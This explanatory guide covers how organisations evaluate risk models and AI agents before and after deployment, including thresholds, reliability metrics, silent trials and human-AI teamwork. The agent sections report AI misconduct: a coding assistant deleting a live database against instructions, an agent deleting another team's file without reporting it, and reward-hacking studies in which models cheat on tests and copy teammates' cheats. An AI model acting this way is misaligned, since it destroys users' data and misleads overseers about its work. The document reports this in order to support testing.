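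Costs still matter for deciding whether to fill all k places, because on a quiet day the tenth-highest score may belong to someone at very low risk. A sensible rule is to apply the stricter of the cost-based and capacity-based thresholds. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested such a rule in 9,000 simulated configurations, and capacity determined the threshold in 80.8% of them, though the exact share depends on the configurations the researchers chose. If capacity often sets the threshold in practice, the organisation should count the people above the cost-based threshold whom nobody checks, because that number supports the case for more staff.

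Staff capacity can even change which model is best. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated sepsis alerts with data on 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals, where one physician assistant covers about 200 patients per shift. The Epic model had an AUROC of 0.826, and the researchers' own model had 0.806. But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model led to 13% more timely detections on average, because it did better among the patients with the highest scores.

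Chan and colleagues also found that fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the detections that the best threshold would achieve. Those fixed thresholds flagged 40 or 80 of the 200 patients regardless of how many the assistant could see, a mismatch that a well-run hospital would probably notice. The simulation also relies on a clinician's estimate that an alert raises the chance of a check from 10% to 60%. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the threshold still matters because too many alerts let low-risk patients take places from high-risk ones, and too few leave staff idle.

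### Small changes in the threshold

In the calibration example, 1,000 cases have a score of exactly 20%. Raising the threshold from 20% to 21% cuts alerts from 1,600 to 600 and sensitivity from 78% to 52%. The AUROC stays at 0.88 because it summarises the ranking over all thresholds. Most models spread their scores more evenly, but scores often cluster, and moving the threshold slightly within a cluster has the same effect.

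Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) describe in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* how developers often choose a threshold on one dataset and report the AUROC on another. If the scores in the second dataset are all lower but ranked as well as before, the AUROC stays the same while the chosen threshold misses far more events. Roberts and colleagues therefore want developers to fix the threshold in advance and report how much sensitivity and specificity change between datasets at that threshold. Their examples are illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is, but the sepsis model that needed a cut-off of 14 at one health system and 37 at another suggests that it can be serious.

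Net benefit can hide these changes too. Once corrected, the model in the calibration example gives the 1,000 cases a risk of 8%. At a threshold of 8%, flagging them adds 1,000 alerts for staff but leaves net benefit at 0.0116, because the expected benefit and harm of acting on these cases are equal.

A simple check is to list the alerts per shift, sensitivity and PPV at the chosen threshold and at values slightly above and below it, along with the number of cases whose classification changes. If many change, the organisation could give cases near the threshold a cheaper response, such as a repeat measurement. Wynants and colleagues also recommend showing the risk itself where there is time to discuss it, since risks of 9% and 11% are nearly the same. In an emergency department, a clear recommendation may be more practical.

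### Objections to net benefit

Many people are uncomfortable putting a number on the harm of a missed cancer, and experts disagree about the number. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A 2013 US guideline lowered the thresholds for preventing heart disease, and a later one raised them. But any organisation that acts on alerts has a threshold, which implies a ratio of harms even if nobody has discussed them. Often the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The system in the 10,000-case example is better than both simple policies whether a caught event is worth 5 false alerts or 50. But if some people think a caught event is worth only 3, the organisation has to settle the disagreement before deploying the system, because at that ratio it isn't worth using.

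A harder objection is that the harms of a wrong decision differ between the people affected. A parent of young children may want a biopsy at a much lower risk than an older person who dreads surgery. Vickers and colleagues reply that if a model is best across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, it is worth using regardless of each patient's preferences. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* that this kind of reasoning rests on assumptions that people rarely examine. Three of these researchers, including Van Calster, also worked on the 2025 guidance.

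Suppose younger patients have a threshold of 5% and older patients have a threshold of 20%. A single decision curve for all patients evaluates the 5% threshold on both groups together, although only the younger patients would use it. The model could look good at 5% because it works well for older patients, and still be worse for younger patients than giving them all a biopsy. When groups are known to have different preferences, it is safer to calculate net benefit for each group at its own threshold.

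Net benefit also leaves out the cost of running the system. To account for it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many cases one would be willing to put through a perfect model to find a single event, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer is 1,000, the net benefit of 0.0115 falls to 0.0105. This works well for a burden on each patient, such as an extra blood test. For fixed costs, it is easier to calculate the cost per net event. If the system costs $100,000 a year and assesses 10,000 cases, each of its 115 net events costs about $870. A decision maker can compare that with what the same money would achieve if spent on another nurse. When the comparison is close, Vickers and colleagues recommend a full decision analysis that lists the benefits, harms and costs separately.

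## What must be checked when the system is a language model or an agent?

Net benefit suits a system that either flags a case or leaves it alone. A language model instead writes free text, such as a summary of a patient's notes or a reply to a customer. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It might look up a booking, check the refund policy and then pay the refund.

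Many different replies can be right, so there is often no single correct answer to compare the output with. A scoring model normally gives the same inputs the same score, but a language model may answer differently each time, and its answer can depend on how the user words the request and what the tools return. An agent can also act on its own mistakes, for example by issuing a wrong refund, whereas a wrong risk score has no effect until somebody acts on it. Because most organisations rent the model from a vendor, it may change after they have tested it.

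*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several failures of this kind. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

### Two agents with 90% success

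Suppose two agents each complete 90% of the tasks in a test. Agent A always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the others. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every task, every time. Running each task once cannot tell them apart, but repeated runs can. If p is the success rate on one task, then over k attempts:

pass@k = chance that at least one attempt succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

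pass^k = chance that every attempt succeeds = pᵏ

The evaluator averages each over all tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency, where T is the number of tasks:

outcome consistency = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

It equals 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task is a coin toss.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
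| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Agent B completes all five runs of a task only 59% of the time, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59.

Which agent is better depends on whether anyone can spot the failures in time. If Agent A's failures all involve group bookings, staff can handle those and leave the rest to the agent. Agent B's failures follow no pattern, but if an automatic check can catch them, such as running the code, a second attempt raises the success rate to 99%. A second attempt doesn't help if the first one paid the wrong person. So pass@k suits work where errors are easy to detect and undo, and pass^k suits work where every customer with the same request should get the same result.

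An agent that fails every task gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1. The score depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with 90% success cannot score below 0.64, while one with 50% success can score 0. Using few runs also inflates the score. With five runs per task, Agent B would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.20. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

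To estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs, evaluators take every possible group of k runs and calculate the share in which all of them succeeded. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability. They found four recurring properties, which they measure in twelve ways.

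| Property | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of a task |
| | Mix of actions | How often each type of action occurs in different runs |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in different runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail, relative to normal success |
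| | Environment | Success when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal success |
| | Wording | Success with paraphrased instructions, relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration | The agent's stated confidence and its success rate (1 − ECE) |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures (AUROC) |
| | Brier | Confidence and outcome, task by task (1 − Brier score) |
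| Safety | Compliance | Tasks without a rule violation, as a share of all tasks |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they occur |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average would hide rare disasters.

Their combined safety score can also hide severe violations. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 2%. An organisation should therefore also ask for the number of severe violations.

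The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and two public benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require the agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. For each model, they took these steps:

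1. Run every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results can still vary because of rounding and server load.
2. Have another language model write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and run these too.
3. Inject faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into tool calls with a probability of 20%.
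4. Change date formats, field names and the layout of the tools' responses.
5. Ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100.
6. Have GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the record of each run and look for rule violations.

### Better calibrated, still inconsistent

Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

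Outcome consistency remained low across all models. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

Stated confidence has become better calibrated, particularly in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct results from incorrect ones, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. This limits how useful stated confidence is to staff deciding which results to check.

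Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but their sensitivity to wording varied widely. The result for faults is weaker than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the tests ran that way, only about 2% of calls ended in an error the agent had to handle. A team that copies this test should count the errors that actually reach the agent.

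Paraphrases also need checking, because they can change the task. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. In another example, the paraphrase changes a customer's three checked bags to three bags "with me", which could change the fee.

The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. These results rely on GPT-4o's judgements, which people have not yet validated, so the exact rates are uncertain.

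### Is reliability just accuracy by another name?

Imperfect agents need separate reliability tests because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that completed every task would also be perfectly consistent and wouldn't need these tests, but they note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

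In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work at a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. They did not measure this range; it is their judgement, and the right figure depends on how much harm a failure would cause and how much work the system handles. For example, an agent that succeeds on 99% of 1,000 daily requests still fails ten times a day.

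They also answer the objection that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly to surprises. They reply that users can reweight or drop measures that don't fit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it means that a buyer can learn little about any particular use from the overall score and should look at the separate measures.

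How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether a person reviews its output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant with such review, but unacceptable without it.

The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks and uses only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps) for each. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. An early preprint also contained a miscalculation of outcome consistency, so figures quoted from it are not comparable with those in the final version. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so a buyer can still use the test procedure but needs new results.

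### When success hides cheating

A success rate can also hide reward hacking, or cheating, which means passing the check on a task without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report this. A test that measured only the free space would count the run as a success.

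The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

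Small differences in this ranking may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's rate. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it harder for buyers to judge whether the scenarios resemble their own work. The company pays for the public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

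Cheating can greatly inflate a success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read the file that contained the answer. The strictest instruction against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given instructions not to cheat.

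Closing the loopholes seems more reliable than forbidding models to use them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple changes to the test environment removed about 88% of the cheating without lowering task success. However, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones, so a test should include tasks that are difficult to complete honestly.

Agents that work together need to be tested together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents in which agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they could see teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated, so a reviewer that catches bad work may not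 stop it from spreading.

### Building a test from real tasks

Public benchmarks help narrow down the candidates, but they rarely match an organisation's tools, rules and customers. They also suffer from contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. Buyers cannot check for this form of leakage. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's published results by the company noze, reports that the model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Contamination may not explain the whole fall, because the new items may be harder.

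A test built from the organisation's own tasks avoids much of this problem:

1. Collect recent tasks from real work, including unusual ones and ones where the right response is to refuse or to ask a person. Remove personal data, keep the tasks private, and check that the vendor may not train on them.
2. For each task, write down the correct final state and the actions that the agent must not take.
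3. Have two people solve the task independently, and fix or drop it if they disagree about the answer.
4. Build a copy of the real tools in which mistakes do no harm, and reset it before every run. Make sure that the agent cannot reach the answers or the grading software.
5. Run each task at least five times, then again with paraphrased instructions, changed formats and tool faults.
6. Keep the complete record of every run, including each tool call, its cost and the agent's stated confidence.

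User reports can suggest forbidden actions for the second step. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. About 43% describe an agent that did more than the user asked, and 17% describe destructive actions such as deletions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave in these ways.

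The records matter because an agent can reach a correct result in a dangerous way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes the right booking without first verifying the caller's identity. The caller was genuine, but a fraudster could exploit the same gap.

### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Errors in the answer key are hard to recognise from the results. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect agent will score 95% and fail the same tasks every time, just as Agent A does. It will also look overconfident if it is rightly confident in its answers to those tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every model. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) warns the US standards institute that such errors can distort reliability measures more than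 accuracy. A person should therefore review any task that an agent fails in every run.

Software can grade some tasks by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, as τ-bench does. For free text, many teams use a second language model as the grader. That grader needs its own test, because it might, for example, pass 95% of good answers but also 20% of bad ones.

| True success rate | Rate the grader reports | Share of passed answers that are bad |
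|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 12% |
| 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 91% | 1% |

At a true rate of 80%, the grader's two kinds of error cancel out and it looks perfect. But it shrinks the gap between the best and worst agents from 35 points to 26. If s is the share of good answers that the grader passes and f is the share of bad ones, the team can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

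To measure s and f, experts should grade a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample needs plenty of bad answers. With 100 bad answers, an f of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors for every agent, so labeling some answers from each agent is safer.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, followed a similar process for a model that looks for cheating. It revised the model several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many cases the model missed. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a model grader was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks. People still need to judge ambiguous cases,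 which may be the ones where the organisation's own rules are unclear.

### Error bars over tasks and runs

Five runs of 26 tasks produce 130 results, but they are not 130 independent pieces of evidence. The team should first average the runs of each task and then calculate the margin from the spread of those averages, where SD is their standard deviation and T is the number of tasks:

margin = 1.96 × SD ÷ √T

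Each of Agent A's task averages is 0 or 1, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points however often the team repeats the tasks. For Agent B, five runs per task reduce the margin to about 5 points. Treating all 130 runs as independent would give 5 points for both agents, less than half of Agent A's true margin. Only adding tasks can narrow that margin, and reaching 5 points would take about 140 tasks in total. Ten variations on one refund request add much less precision than ten unrelated requests.

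The same caution applies to severe errors. If none occurs in 130 independent runs, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at about 2.3%. But if the occurrence of an error depends entirely on the task, the runs amount to only 26 observations, one per task, and the limit is about 11%.

### When the vendor changes the model

As with a retrained scoring model, a vendor's update can change which cases an agent fails without changing its average success rate. Agent A might start to complete group bookings and fail ordinary refunds instead. The organisation should stay on the exact model version it tested, if the vendor allows this, and ask for notice before that version is withdrawn. It should also record the instructions, settings and tools used in the test, because changing any of them can have a similar effect.

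Before switching, the team should run the old and new versions on the same tasks and list those that only the old one completes. The new version will fail some of these by chance. If the team ran Agent B twice on 200 tasks without changing anything, about 36 tasks would have a different result the second time. The team should repeat the tasks whose results changed before blaming the update.

Any rule that relies on confidence also needs a new check when the model changes. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) took software that predicts from the first steps of a run whether a coding agent will succeed or fail, and tested it on agents it had not been trained on. Differences between agents were mostly small, but the predicted chance of success was off by about 14 percentage points for one agent, and the predicted chance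 of failure by about 11 for another. A second benchmark did not confirm the pattern. Still, an organisation that lets an agent act alone above a certain confidence could not have known in advance which new model would produce such large errors.

Published results can change even when the model does not. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark because the earlier evaluation had been misconfigured, and said it had also updated some of its alignment tests. A buyer who compares old and new figures may therefore be comparing results from different tests.

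The organisation's own test set also becomes less reliable over time, especially if the team uses it to adjust the agent's instructions. The team should set some tasks aside for the final comparison and regularly add new ones from recent work.

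## How can a system be tried with its users before anyone depends on it?

Tests on stored cases can show how often a risk model or an agent is right, but not whether live data will reach the system in time or what people will do with its answers. Researchers therefore advise introducing a system in stages, so that problems appear while they can affect only a few people. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages, starting with the model's development. An organisation that already has a finished model can work with four stages.

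| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test on stored cases | Ranking, calibration, weak groups | Faults in live data, people's reactions |
| Silent trial | Missing or late inputs, current performance, number of alerts | People's reactions, effect on outcomes |
| Limited live use | Confusing displays, ignored alerts, extra work, frequent harms | Modest benefits, rare harms |
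| Wider release with a comparison group | Effect on outcomes | Very rare harms, effects of later changes |

In a silent trial, the system runs on live data, but the people making decisions do not see its outputs, so its mistakes cannot hurt anyone.

### What silent trials have caught

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data but 0.50 in a silent trial at a Toronto children's hospital, where it classified all 523 kidneys as blocked.

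The model's AUROC was low on the new images mainly because of their file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUROC rose to about 0.84. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more blockages on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Splitting the original images differently could not have exposed the file format problem.

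The repair did not fix the threshold. The team had aimed for a sensitivity of 90%, but the repaired system's was 99%, with a specificity of only 26%. After retraining the model, they ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUROC was 0.92 and the specificity 52%. They needed new cases because they had already used those in the first trial to find and correct faults.

Performance can also fall for less obvious reasons. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a language-model system that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. Its F1 for current side effects was 0.92 on stored notes but 0.72 in a three-month silent run on 884 notes. The first figure covers only detection, while the second also covers the cause of each side effect and how certain the doctor was,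 but the system had scored at least 0.92 on those labels on stored notes too. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in documentation and in the mix of cases.

A review cited in *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that the practice is still not standardised. CANAIRI, an international group introduced in *Artificial intelligence in context*, aims to write guidance for it.

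### Running a silent trial

1. Connect the system to the live data feeds it will use, not to a cleaned research copy.
2. Freeze the model, the threshold and the software that prepares the data. For a language model, freeze the instructions and tools as well. Store the version with every output.
3. Hide the outputs from the staff who make decisions and from the people who determine the outcomes. A reviewer who knows that a patient had a high score may look harder for the disease.
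4. Set the duration by the number of events. At a base rate of 3% and 100 new cases a day, collecting the 370 or so events needed for a precise estimate of sensitivity takes about four months, plus the time until the last outcomes are known.
5. Count every eligible case, including those for which the system gave no output, and look at the results month by month.
6. Write down in advance what would stop the trial, such as a broken data feed or a model that flags nearly everyone. After a repair, start counting again with new cases.

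The stopping rules should also cover cases where the system flags what appears to be an immediate danger that staff have missed. A clinician outside the care team could review the most extreme scores and step in if necessary. The trial team should log each intervention, because the trial is then no longer silent for that patient.

STEP, software built by Campanella and colleagues, handles much of the routine work for pathology. Three institutions used it to test a model that predicts a cancer mutation from tissue slides. STEP checks for new slides on a schedule and gives each combination of slide and model version a unique key, so that overlapping searches do not count a slide twice. It also records failed runs, so the team can calculate the failure rate and turnaround time as well as the accuracy. Campanella and colleagues show that the software works with different hospital systems, but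 they state that this does not establish any benefit to patients.

### Measuring the person and the system together

The decisions people make with a system can be more or less accurate than its advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice.

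Wrong advice can make users much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The system was simulated, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong, so these figures may not apply to a real product.

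In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed an answer depended largely on whether they thought a source supported the model's answer.

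| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Citations that looked convincing therefore helped physicians accept good advice but made it harder for them to reject bad advice. The second row is based on only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The published counts also imply that the model alone was right in about 87.5% of the same decisions, a higher share than the physicians got right with its help.

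*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

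The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research group tested three tasks in the same way, and two of them show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

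Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but an update on generative AI found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and finds that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison cannot establish the cause. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

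Randomised trials with doctors have had similar results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. However, they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

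Given these averages, a human reviewer is an untested safeguard until somebody measures what the reviewer adds. The averages are not a reason to remove the reviewer, because the experiments measured only some aspects of performance and an organisation may need a human decision for legal or safety reasons.

Cases from the silent trial work well for such a test. The team can ask staff to decide some of them with the system's output and others without it, then compare both results with those of the system alone. The sample needs to include plenty of cases the system got wrong, because a random sample may contain very few.

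Agreement among staff is a poor measure of accuracy, because people who follow the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong. When Gallifant and colleagues gave 17 research staff their system's suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds and agreement on severity grades rose sharply. One measure of accuracy improved modestly, but the accuracy of the grades did not clearly change.

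### What the operations team should check

Many of the technical checks come from *The ML Test Score*, which Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google published in 2017. It contains 28 tests in four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a high score in model development cannot make up for missing monitoring.

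Newer checklists keep much of this and add checks on how users respond. For example, *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends a pilot that examines whether alerts reach the right person, whether staff understand them, and why staff override them. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct research on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

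An operations team can test most of the following during the silent trial:

| Check | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Remove each input in turn. The system should report the gap or withhold its output, not silently fill in a normal value. |
| Late inputs | Compare the time of each measurement with the time it reached the system. |
| Response time | Measure the slowest responses at the busiest hour, not only the average. |
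| Fallback | Switch the system off during a planned drill and see whether staff can carry on. |
| Logging | Pick ten past outputs and reconstruct the inputs, the version, who would have received each one and when. |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version and time how long it takes. |
| Staffing | Match the alerts to the rota, including nights and weekends. |

Missing inputs can leave a system unable to assess a large share of cases. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, describe a glaucoma system that could analyse the eye photographs of only 277 of 414 participants, so its AUROC of 0.80 does not measure performance on the other third.

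Averages can also hide staffing problems. Even if alerts occur at random, a system that averages 15 per shift will raise more than 20 in about one shift in twelve, and in practice alerts often cluster.

### Limited live use

Live use should begin in one ward, branch or team, with someone watching closely. For agents, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot in which a person explicitly approves the agent's work, the agent has limited privileges, and staff have a tested fallback. Approval only helps if people actually check the agent's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a suggestion should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it.

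DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for this stage in health care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should state who the intended users are, how the system fits into care, and what effect it should have on patients. They should also report safety problems, any changes to the system during the study, and how people used the system, including how often they departed from its recommendations. These items are just as useful for a bank or a benefits office. DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark, so the organisation still has to decide which results would end the pilot.

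A pilot can expose frequent problems, but by the rule of three, even several hundred uses without serious harm cannot rule out rare ones.

### Why successful alerts can look false

Before launch, the team should record how often the event occurs, how many cases staff catch unaided, how quickly they act, and how much time the work takes. The team can't reconstruct all of this after launch, when the system's effects will distort the data.

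Suppose the system in the 10,000-case example goes live. Without treatment, 180 of its 762 alerts would precede an event. If staff act on every alert and prevent half of those events, only 90 will occur. The figures then look worse because the system is working:

| | Silent trial | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by an event | 180 | 90 |
| Alerts not followed by an event | 582 | 672 |
| Events without an alert | 120 | 120 |
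| Apparent PPV | 23.6% | 11.8% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

A manager who looked only at the positive predictive value might switch off a system that had prevented 90 events. Retraining on these data could do further damage, because the model would learn that patients similar to those whose events were prevented are at low risk. Live use can also make a system look better than it is, for instance when an alert prompts a test that finds a mild case nobody would otherwise have recorded.

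The remedy is to hide the alerts from staff in a group of cases, which is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the alerts help. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) calls for such a comparison group unless researchers can show that the model did not influence care. If the organisation hid the alerts for a random half of the 10,000 cases, it would expect 150 events in that half and 105 in the other. The difference of 45 events is a direct measure of the alerts' benefit, and the half with hidden alerts still gives an undistorted PPV.

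A comparison with the period before launch is cheaper but weaker, since a new treatment or a mild winter could produce the same change.

### When to run a randomised trial

Good advice does not guarantee better outcomes, as a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics shows. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a GPT-4o assistant. It enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

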